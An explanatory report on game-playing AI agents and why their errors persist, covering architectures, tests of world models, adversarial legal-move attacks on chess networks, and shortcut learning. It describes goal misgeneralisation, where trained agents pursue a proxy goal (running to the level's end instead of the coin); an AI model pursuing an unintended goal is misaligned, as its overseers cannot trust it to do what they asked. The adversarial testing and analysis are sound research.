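# Why errors persist in game AI built from interacting learned components

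## How a game agent is assembled from learned components

A game agent is a program that plays a game by choosing one action after another. Most strong agents now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such an agent can play well and still fail at something easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that usually beat the built-in opponent in the Atari game Pong by 19 points. When the opponent was modified to stand still whenever the ball flew towards the agent, the agent lost by 15 points, although returning the ball was no harder than before.

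Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions, receive a reward such as a change in the score, and adjust themselves to make rewarding actions more likely. The adjustable part is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of numerical weights. Playing a game involves several jobs, including reading the screen, judging a position, predicting the results of actions and remembering what has happened. Most current agents divide these jobs in one of four ways. In all four designs, one part's output becomes another's input during play, and in most it also becomes training data, so errors can spread both during play and through training.

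### One network from pixels to actions

The Pong agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a design that *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested on seven Atari games. A single network takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number per available action. Each number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except for a small share of random moves for exploration. The network had no built-in information about balls, paddles or rules. The design beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three.

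With one network there seems to be nowhere for an error to spread. But the network supplies much of its own training material. Its target for an action is

target = r + γ · max Q(next position, next action),

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and Q is the network's own estimate from a moment earlier. If the network overrates the next position, the target for the present one is too high as well. The agent's choices also determine which positions it trains on. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently prefers to move left: its data then come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, until the preference flips and the data flip with it. To damp such loops they stored the most recent million frames in a replay memory and trained on random draws from it. That evens out the agent's experience, though it cannot add situations the agent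 has never been in.

### Policy and value networks with tree search

Playing chess and Go well requires looking ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses a policy network and a value network. The policy network gives each available move a probability. The value network estimates how the game will end from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both are outputs, or "heads", of one shared network.

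AlphaZero uses both outputs to guide a tree search rather than to pick a move directly. The search looks ahead through possible continuations, using the exact rules of the game, supplied by the programmers. The policy network guides the search towards plausible moves, and the value network evaluates the positions it reaches. During training, each search ran 800 simulations, and each simulation followed a path from the current position to a new one. The search visits moves more often when they turn out well, and each move's final share of the visits, written π, determines what AlphaZero plays.

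The training games come from self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. For chess there were 44 million of them, beginning with random weights. After each game the programme of updates reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

in which z is the game's result, v the value estimate, p the policy network's probabilities and θ the weights; the last term only keeps the weights small. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The second pulls the policy towards the visit shares. So the search produces the policy network's training target, finished games produce the value network's, and the updated networks then play the next games and guide the next searches.

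This example uses invented numbers to trace one move through the loop. Black can play A, which loses, or B, which keeps the game even. The policy network is roughly right, giving B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.3. But the value network misjudges the kind of position that A leads to and scores it +0.4 for Black. The search therefore keeps returning to A, and may spend 600 of its 800 visits there unless it runs deep enough to find the refutation. In that case, A's share of the visits, 0.75, becomes the policy network's target for A. Training on that target shifts the policy network's preference from B towards A, so in the next search from a similar position, both networks favour A.

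The result of the game can correct this mistake. If White finds the refutation, z is −1 for Black and the value estimate comes down. But White uses the same value network and may miss the refutation for the same reason Black did. Black may then win, and the result reinforces the mistake. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. The same paper notes that every move yields a new policy target, while a whole game yields only one independent result for the value network to learn from. When AlphaZero runs few simulations, its search is not guaranteed to improve the policy. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) avoids this problem by using a modified search.

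Self-play training evidently removes most errors. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that training games would also include moves the policy network rated low. The finished program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine. This report is about the errors that seldom arise in self-play, or that seldom lead to a loss when they do.

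### A learned model with a planner or a controller

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game. When they aren't available, an agent can use a learned model, which predicts the result of an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules with a learned model. A representation function turns the board or screen into an internal state. A dynamics function predicts the next internal state and the expected reward from the current state and a candidate action. A prediction function estimates move probabilities and a value from each state.

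The search runs entirely on these internal states, and its visit shares again become the policy target. In Atari, where episodes are long, MuZero also uses the search for part of the value target. To compute this target, it sums the rewards of the next few steps and adds the search's estimate of all later rewards. The value output therefore learns partly from an estimate it helped produce, much as in DQN.

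*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent for a car-racing game and a scene from the shooter Doom, built from three components trained one after another. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent acting at random. They used the recorded frames to train a vision component that compresses each frame into a short code, 32 numbers long for racing and 64 for Doom. They then used the codes and the recorded actions to train a memory component that predicts the next code. Last, they trained a controller that chooses actions from the current code and the memory component's internal state. The racing controller has 867 weights, while the vision component has more than four million.

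In the Doom experiment, the controller trained entirely on the memory component's predictions instead of the real game, including predictions of whether the player had just died. Any information that an early component leaves out is therefore missing for every later one. For example, the vision component did not always preserve the number of monsters in the room, and the controller could not recover it from anywhere else, though the controller still met the survival target in the real game. Data collected through random play also covers only the situations that random play can reach. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeating the cycle, with the improved controller collecting new data for the model. The controller's behavior then begins to determine what the model can learn.

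### A language model in a harness

The newest design starts with a general-purpose language model already trained on text and often on images. Software called a harness supplies the model with observations, memory and tools. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for four puzzle games, with modules that can be switched on and off. A perception module turns the game into text such as "Box at (2,3)", either by reading the game's internal data or by having the model describe a screenshot. A memory module stores recent positions and moves, along with the model's written reflection on its last action. The model takes all this as input and outputs the next move.

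The gains depended on the game. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, improved its score from 2 to 8 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from 106 to 647 in Candy Crush, but its score in 2048 stayed at 128. These tests included only a few runs per game, and the models are now old. Harnessed models have since gone much further. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes four Gemini 4 Argon agents that wrote 2,783 small programs and defeated the final boss of Minecraft in about 27 hours. The agents controlled their characters through a software library rather than a keyboard and mouse, so the harness supplied part of the skill.

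Here an error can spread without a training step. The model's reflection on one move is part of its input for the next, and a mistaken sentence can stay in memory until the harness removes it. Luo and colleagues list stale summaries, conflicting records and retrieval that misses a rule change among the causes of unreliable memory.

### Parts trained together, apart or not at all

These designs also differ in how much a failure in play can change the part that caused it. In joint training, a shared objective adjusts several parts at once. DQN is the simplest case, since one error signal adjusts the whole network, from the layers that process pixels to the action values. MuZero trains its three functions together over five predicted steps, so a bad value prediction can change how the agent represents the board.

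When components are trained separately, each has its own objective. In Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, only the controller received the game's reward, not the vision or memory components. If the controller drives badly because the vision component's code omits something, the poor score changes the controller but not the code. Schrittwieser and colleagues object to separate training because the agent cannot shape its representation or model for planning, and modelling errors may compound.

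One reason to separate an agent's components is convenience. Ha and Schmidhuber note that they could have trained vision and memory together but found it more practical to train them separately, which took under an hour for each on one graphics processor. Separation can also make an agent easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari agents that first extract objects, then compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and only then select an action. A person can read each intermediate result and delete any input the agent shouldn't use. MuZero can't be inspected this way because its training doesn't require its internal states to correspond to the true state of the game.

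A harness usually connects models without training them further. Zhang and colleagues tuned the wording of their prompts but did not change the models' weights, so a lost game could affect later play only through what the memory module recorded. Agents also commonly combine ready-made models with components trained for game tasks. Some Minecraft agents in Luo and colleagues' survey use a ready-made language model to set subgoals and a controller that other researchers had already trained to carry out such subgoals. These two components may not have run together before they are used in the game.

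### What can change, and what robustness means

Researchers usually train one agent per game, even when the method is general. For example, Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go. Most of the changes discussed below are smaller than a switch of game. The scores in this table come from Blüml and colleagues' tests of agents trained with PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning method, on the unmodified games.

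| What changes | Example | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The player's boxer in Boxing turns red | 99 → −1 |
| Layout | Ms. Pac-Man gets a different maze | 7,225 → 357 |
| Rules or dynamics | The cars in Freeway stand still while the chicken crosses | 31 → 8 |
| Opponent | Two police cars constantly chase the robber in Bank Heist | 1,062 → 0 |
| Goal | In giveaway draughts, the player who loses all their pieces wins | no test |

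Some of these changes are harder than others. In the same study, people who had practised the original game also did notably worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though their performance dropped much less than the agents' did.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a "context" as everything that fixes one version of a game: the starting position, the way actions change the state (the dynamics), the image or data the agent receives, and the reward. The agent is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another, and the generalisation gap is its average return on the training set minus its average return on the test set. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent plays well, since an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero. For the agent, an opponent is part of the dynamics, because a different opponent changes what follows from a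 move.

A context can be new to an agent without being a different kind of context. In Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, agents typically train on 200 levels and then play levels from the generator's full range in testing, so most test levels are new but come from the same source. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those the agent met in training. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines this precisely by requiring that the training and test distributions have different supports, meaning that they do not cover the same set of contexts. For example, a red boxer is out of distribution for an agent that trained only with a white one.

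An agent is robust if it keeps performing well under a stated set of changes or opponents. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes this by scoring an agent on its return under the worst disturbance in the set, which can be much lower than its average. In Boxing, IMPALA, one of the stronger agents in Blüml and colleagues' tests, scored 94 in the normal game and 94 with the boxers' positions switched, but −3 with the red boxer. Its average over the two changes is about 45, and its worst case is −3. It is robust to the switch, but calling it "robust" without naming the changes would be uninformative.

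A low score can also come from bad luck. In the Atari tests, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice, so even a faultless agent would sometimes miss a ball. These slips vary from game to game and average out over many games. A systematic error recurs whenever its conditions do, so playing more games measures it more precisely but doesn't average it out. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo, the PPO agents' typical score over thirty episodes fell from 13,525 to 0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.

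AlphaZero's search averages the value estimates of many positions, and Silver and colleagues expect the network's errors largely to cancel in that average. Errors cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the value network overrates every position of a certain kind, averaging its estimates for a thousand of them does not remove the error, and an opponent who can bring about such positions can exploit it repeatedly.

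## What counts as evidence that an agent understands its game

An error that seldom makes an agent lose is easy to miss, so people usually judge what an agent has learned by indirect signs. The agent may score highly or correctly predict what can happen next. Researchers may decode correct facts about the game from its network. If the agent is a language model, it may state the rules without a mistake. An agent that shows such signs has apparent understanding of its game, but it may not play well after a change of layout, rules or opponent.

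### Scores, probes, predictions and stated rules

A high score shows that the agent chose well in the situations it met. But any agent whose choices are right in those situations gets the same score, whatever its choices depend on. For example, the Pong agent's winning scores gave no sign that it would lose to an opponent that stood still.

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal activity, usually without changing the network. A typical chess probe sorts each of the 64 squares into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of the six piece types in either colour. If it does this accurately for new games, the network's activity carries information about the board in an easily readable form, but the network may not use that information to choose moves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also note in *General agents contain world models* that because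 researchers train probes on labelled examples, the knowledge could lie in the agent, in the probe or in the two jointly. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an output, can mislead in a similar way in Pong.

Correct predictions are more direct evidence that an agent knows the rules. If a network has learned from game records to continue a sequence of moves, researchers can count how often the next move it rates most likely is legal. A rate near 100% means that it seldom breaks the rules in positions like those in the test. But *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that scores over 99% with no information about the board. The game is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which the players keep dropping disks until the board is full. The predictor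 always gives every column a probability of one in seven. Since a move is illegal only when its column is full, almost every prediction is legal.

If a language model states a rule correctly, that shows it can produce the statement on request. The rules of popular games appear in many texts, so a model can state them without being able to play. It takes a separate test to show whether the model applies the rule in a given position, and models sometimes act in ways that contradict facts they have just stated.

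### Testing whether predictions fit together

The Connect Four predictor fails because it treats all positions alike. Vafa and colleagues used this observation to design two coherence tests for any game with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be legal after one sequence and illegal after the other. The second requirement comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The continuation that separates two states can be long. On a nearly empty 1,000-row board, two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so checking only the next move doesn't distinguish them.

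For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled pairs of sequences that end in the same state. They generated 30 continuations that the network accepted after one sequence, meaning it gave every step a probability above 1%, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A single disagreement counted as failure. For the distinction test, they sampled pairs of different states and looked at continuations that are valid from only one of the two. One measure was how many of these the network also accepted from only that state.

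They first applied the tests to navigation, using Manhattan taxi rides to train networks to continue a list of directions from a starting point to a destination. One network learned from shortest routes. For journeys it had not seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, nearly all of its next turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time. A second network learned from random walks through the same streets. They also tested two existing Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

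Vafa and colleagues then tested whether incoherence affected the network's performance in use. At random points, they replaced the network's chosen step with the legal step it rated least likely and let it continue.

| Training data | Same state recognised (compression) | Different states separated (distinction recall) | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
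| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 6% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 1% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The two Othello networks had similar results on the older measures, which were legal next moves and probes, but only the one trained on synthetic games kept producing legal games when something unexpected happened. Strong players steer games into a narrow range of positions, so a network trained only on their games gets little training in distinguishing other positions.

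The errors were also systematic rather than random. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, it had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They got a map much closer to the real one when they used correct routes corrupted at random, at the same error rate.

A reasonable objection to the compression scores is that a network trained on championship games learns which moves are good as well as which are legal. It may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, and the test then counts that move as one the network treats as illegal. The detours are better evidence on this point because they check whether the moves the network ranks highest are legal.

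### Attacking chess models with legal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) caused such disruptions deliberately. They used several methods to train 24 chess networks, each on records of 500,000 to 16 million games. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. Each network then played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves and won as soon as the network answered with an illegal one. The most effective adversary considered all its legal moves and picked the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

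The adversary drew illegal moves from every network. Against a network trained on ten million random games, it succeeded from 97% of starting positions. The networks trained on large collections of human or engine games seemed much safer. One trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess made an illegal move in under 40% of games that started from openings in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network was safe mainly because play kept returning to familiar positions, so they started games with random legal moves instead. The adversary then succeeded in 67% of games after ten random moves per player and 86% after thirty. After thirty, even an opponent that moved at random drew an illegal reply in half the games, up from 11% with familiar openings.

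A 99.98% legal-move rate is compatible with these results because it is an average over positions from ordinary play, while an adversary chooses positions to make the network fail. These networks are small and predict moves without search, so the figures don't apply to chess engines, which have the rules built in. The results do show that a near-perfect prediction rate may be weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

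Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the network relied on the board decoded by a probe. They built another adversary, which chose moves that made the decoded board most wrong. If the network relied on that board, this should have led it to play illegal moves. The adversary was weak, and sometimes did worse than letting the network choose White's moves as well. When it did get networks trained on large collections to play an illegal move, the decoded board was usually accurate enough to show that the move was illegal. Training the network and the probe together barely helped. The changes to internal activity that would improve the decoded board were almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move.

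*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes contrary evidence from Othello. Li and colleagues decoded the board from an Othello network, then altered the activity that represented it. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when that board could not have occurred in training. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, since it shows that the represented board affects the output. Because a decoded board can guide play in one network and hardly affect it in another, researchers have to intervene on a network to find out how much its play depends on the board it represents.

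### Stating a rule and using it

We can ask language models to explain a concept, which gives us a kind of evidence that game networks can't supply. When people explain a concept well, that is strong evidence that they understand it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and write incorrect haikus, so one question exposes the mistake.

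"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid, and calls the correct one f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on the set agrees with f* everywhere. A language model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but f ≠ f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A test designed for people is therefore valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

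Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

- When asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, the models failed 40% of the time.
- When asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
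- When asked whether a given example fitted, they had a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. Here the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means that about 27% of the answers were wrong.

To test for inconsistency, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge it. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its earlier work in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, contradicted itself in only 2%. Yet it was no better than GPT-4o at generating examples and worse at editing them, so a model can evidently be more consistent without using concepts more correctly.

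The definition assumes that anyone who can define these concepts can also use them. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of mistakes an informed person wouldn't make, but give no human scores on the same questions. Some of the tasks may be harder than giving a definition. The models they tested are also old by now.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and to puzzles closer to games. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models now score close to the maximum on the original version. *PotARCin* added five tasks to each of 400 puzzles from that version: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted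 pair, and find an input that would lead to a given output. It also introduced 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that could not have been in any model's training data.

| Model | ARC: standard test | ARC: all five tasks | ARC: all five, if independent | P-ARC: standard test | P-ARC: all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
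| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |

On the original puzzles, models passed all five tasks 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they passed the standard test. Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passes each of five unrelated tasks 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time. The "if independent" column gives the product of each model's five pass rates. Every model passed all five tasks more often than this product predicts, because puzzles that are easy in one task tend to be easy in the others.

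Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Testing different uses of a rule therefore exposes failures that repetition misses, though the difference is small and comes from one model. Much of the unreliability appears even when the task stays the same.

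The other result concerns models that had already written a correct program for the rule. When such a model gave a wrong answer in another task, its program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. Beger and colleagues describe this as models contradicting their own rule, but a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so the models' error rates are more informative. The counts in the paper imply that, on the original puzzles, these models misjudged 7% of the pairs, failed to find a valid input 10% of the time and failed to invent a valid pair 16% of the time. On the new puzzles the rates were 19%, 30% and 40%, from much smaller samples. The models did each task in a fresh session without seeing their program. Models that stated the rule correctly were therefore likely to use it correctly on the original puzzles, but considerably less likely to do so on the new ones.

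### When robust play requires a model of the game

Tests can only sample the ways in which a game might change. Richens and Everitt approached the question from the other side and proved what an agent must have learned if it copes with every change of a certain kind. Their theorem concerns regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best reward possible. It also concerns causal models, which describe how changing one thing in the environment would change the others. Let σ be a change to the environment, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value, and let π_σ be the agent's policy when σ is in force. The agent must satisfy

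E[reward under π_σ] ≥ E[reward under the best policy for σ] − δ

for every σ in a large set. This set contains all "local interventions", which alter a single variable without regard to the others, and all random mixtures of them. In almost every environment that meets two further conditions, the agent's choices then contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. For small δ, the error in the model shrinks in proportion to δ, and with perfect play it disappears.

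A player's choices can reveal its model of the game, as an example with invented numbers shows. The player can take a sure 0.8 points or gamble on a hidden gate, which pays 1 point if it is open. The gate is open with probability p if left alone. The experimenter announces that she will force it open with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the gamble is worth q + (1 − q)p. A perfect player switches to the gamble when this reaches 0.8. If the player switches at q = 0.6, then 0.6 + 0.4p = 0.8, so the experimenter can infer from the choices alone that p is 0.5. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

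Good results in one version of a game do not meet the theorem's premises.

To show that it understands its game, an agent must do well under a large set of changes to that game. Suppose that in every training game a lamp is lit exactly when a gate is open. The gate might light the lamp, or the lamp's switch might open the gate. An agent that walks to the gate whenever the lamp is lit scores perfectly either way, and ordinary games can't show which is true. To find out, someone has to light the lamp by hand and see whether the gate opens.

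An agent that understands its game must also have *low regret*. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible play, so a high score alone doesn't show that regret is low. AlphaZero's record against Stockfish, for example, shows how it compares with another player, but not how far either is from perfect play.

The theorem also requires that the best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were best under every change, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment. Many small changes to a game leave the best policy the same, so coping with them is weak evidence that the agent has a model of the game.

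Finally, the agent's choice *must not change the environment* in ways that affect the reward. Tasks such as classifying images meet this condition, but games hardly ever do, because a move changes the position. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequences of decisions.

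Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told which change has occurred. The assumption makes the agent's task easier, but this strengthens the theorem, because an agent that can cope with unannounced changes needs at least as much knowledge.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents that face new goals in a fixed environment. This version does allow actions to change the environment. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

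√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when pushed. The agent can meet its goal by pressing a left button and then seeing the door open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or by pressing a right button and then seeing it open more than 20 times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. Researchers can estimate how often the door opens by varying the threshold of 20 and noting where the agent switches buttons.

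The bound is useful only for long goals. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, it is 0.71 when n = 2, which rules out nothing, and 0.1 when n = 51. If the agent's success rate is half the best possible, the bound at n = 51 is 0.14. Richens and colleagues proved that no such reconstruction is possible for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because these agents don't need a model. The original proof covered agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

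This result also doesn't cover most game agents, because they pursue a single goal. AlphaZero, for example, tries to win and can't be instructed to lose a rook first. Even an agent that met the theorem's conditions might fail when the rules change. Richens and colleagues show that handling changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. If two features of a game always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know the causal direction once someone alters one of them.

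Both theorems show that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one. A vast table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, and the transition probabilities could be recovered from it, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. An agent may also have learned an accurate model but plan so badly with it that little of the model can be recovered from its choices.

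### When failure does not show missing knowledge

That possibility is part of a broader objection to inferring what an agent knows from its failures. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass by cheating, or fail from anxiety despite knowing the material. They argue that researchers who study language models usually guard against mistaking success for competence, but forget that a competent model can fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that passing one test doesn't establish a capacity and failing one doesn't rule it out.

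Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a competent model can fail. First, the test may demand something beyond the skill it is meant to measure. In one study they discuss, people appeared to beat language models at complex grammar, but had received instructions and practice. Once the models saw a few examples in the prompt, they did as well or better. Second, the model may have too little computation, as when it must answer without working through intermediate steps. Third, one mechanism in the network may interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can develop a general method while memorised answers still cause errors, until further training removes them.

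Any failure could be explained in this way if the explanation needed no support. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes that a failure is compatible with competence only if some plausible explanation accounts for it better than a lack of the capacity does. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" meets this standard, since language models receive words in chunks and don't see the letters directly.

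By that standard, the objection is partly valid for the ARC results. Beger and colleagues ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 no reasoning budget, its rate of passing all five tasks on the original puzzles fell from 38% to 22%, so computation matters and a larger budget might have raised the other scores. The extra demand of writing code explains fewer of the failures, since about 85% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong grid.

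The objection is weaker against the chess results. The adversary used the same notation as the training games, and the network only had to name a move, as it always did. Many of the networks became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity see this as a flaw in the networks' knowledge of chess, because a network that represented the board abstractly would not be affected by the number of moves it took to get there. It could also be a difficulty with long inputs that leaves that knowledge intact. But length is a weaker explanation for why ten random opening moves per player made the Lichess network so much easier to defeat.

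An agent may repeat an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has the knowledge and fails to apply it. The difference doesn't matter to an opponent as long as the failure recurs, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to repair the agent. An agent that has never learned what a gate does needs new experience, while one that has learned it but still chooses based on the lamp may already have had all the experience it needs.

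## Correct play for the wrong reason

An agent may learn to walk to a gate when a lamp is lit because, in training, the lamp is lit only when the gate is open. The lamp is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but doesn't make the action right. If someone rewires the lamp, the agent may keep walking to a closed gate and appear to have no skill.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

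*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats goal misgeneralisation as a kind of shortcut learning in which the agent learns a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy. More can go wrong in this case, because an agent that has kept its skill can get a long way towards the wrong outcome, while one that has lost it mostly blunders.

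### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows a fixed rule that moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of more than 99% between their heights. An agent can return most balls by copying the height of the opponent's paddle. That paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

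Researchers noticed the problem in SCoBots, agents that extract objects and relations before choosing an action. The last stage of a SCoBot can be a readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Ordinary deep networks have no such tree to read, so the researchers also changed the game to test the agents. In one version, the opponent was invisible but played as usual. SCoBots and deep agents trained on the normal game both fell to about the level of random play.

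The other version is LazyEnemy, which produced the Pong result at the start of this report. The game's source code isn't public, so the researchers alter the console's memory while the game runs. While the ball flies towards the agent, they hold the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. This removes the cue just when the agent has to position its own paddle.

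Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) added a control in *HackAtari*. PPO agents trained on the normal game averaged 16.0 points there and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 in that version. The algorithm and network can therefore learn the modified game, and the first group failed because of what they had learned from the normal one.

Importance maps had not revealed this. For the deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that watches the ball and aims past its opponent. But the maps don't show how an agent uses the highlighted objects. A network might, for example, use the ball to tell which way play is moving and the opponent's paddle to decide where to go. The map would highlight both, so an observer would have no reason to suspect that the agent couldn't locate the ball without the opponent's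 paddle.

Another possible explanation for the LazyEnemy result is that a motionless opponent is unfamiliar and confuses a network that does track the ball. This is less likely for the SCoBots, because their decision tree shows the cue directly. The evidence for the deep agents is indirect, though the normal game clearly doesn't make every agent fail in the same way. In later tests by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA agents fell from 9 points to 6 in LazyEnemy. Two PPO agents that saw the objects without the background fell from 18 to 12 and from 19 to 12, although the opponent's paddle was still in view.

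Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by removing the opponent from the objects the agents could use. The resulting agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. This kind of repair works only if the agent's inputs are readable and someone already knows which one is misleading.

### Making Atari games easier

One game could be a special case, so Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts across the Atari collection. Their 2025 version of HackAtari contains 224 variations of 33 games. Most of these variations are meant to be simplifications, which the researchers defined as variations where people did at least as well as in the original. An agent that scores lower in a harder game may have relied on the wrong cue, or it may just not be good enough for that game. If the variation is easier, the second explanation is much less likely.

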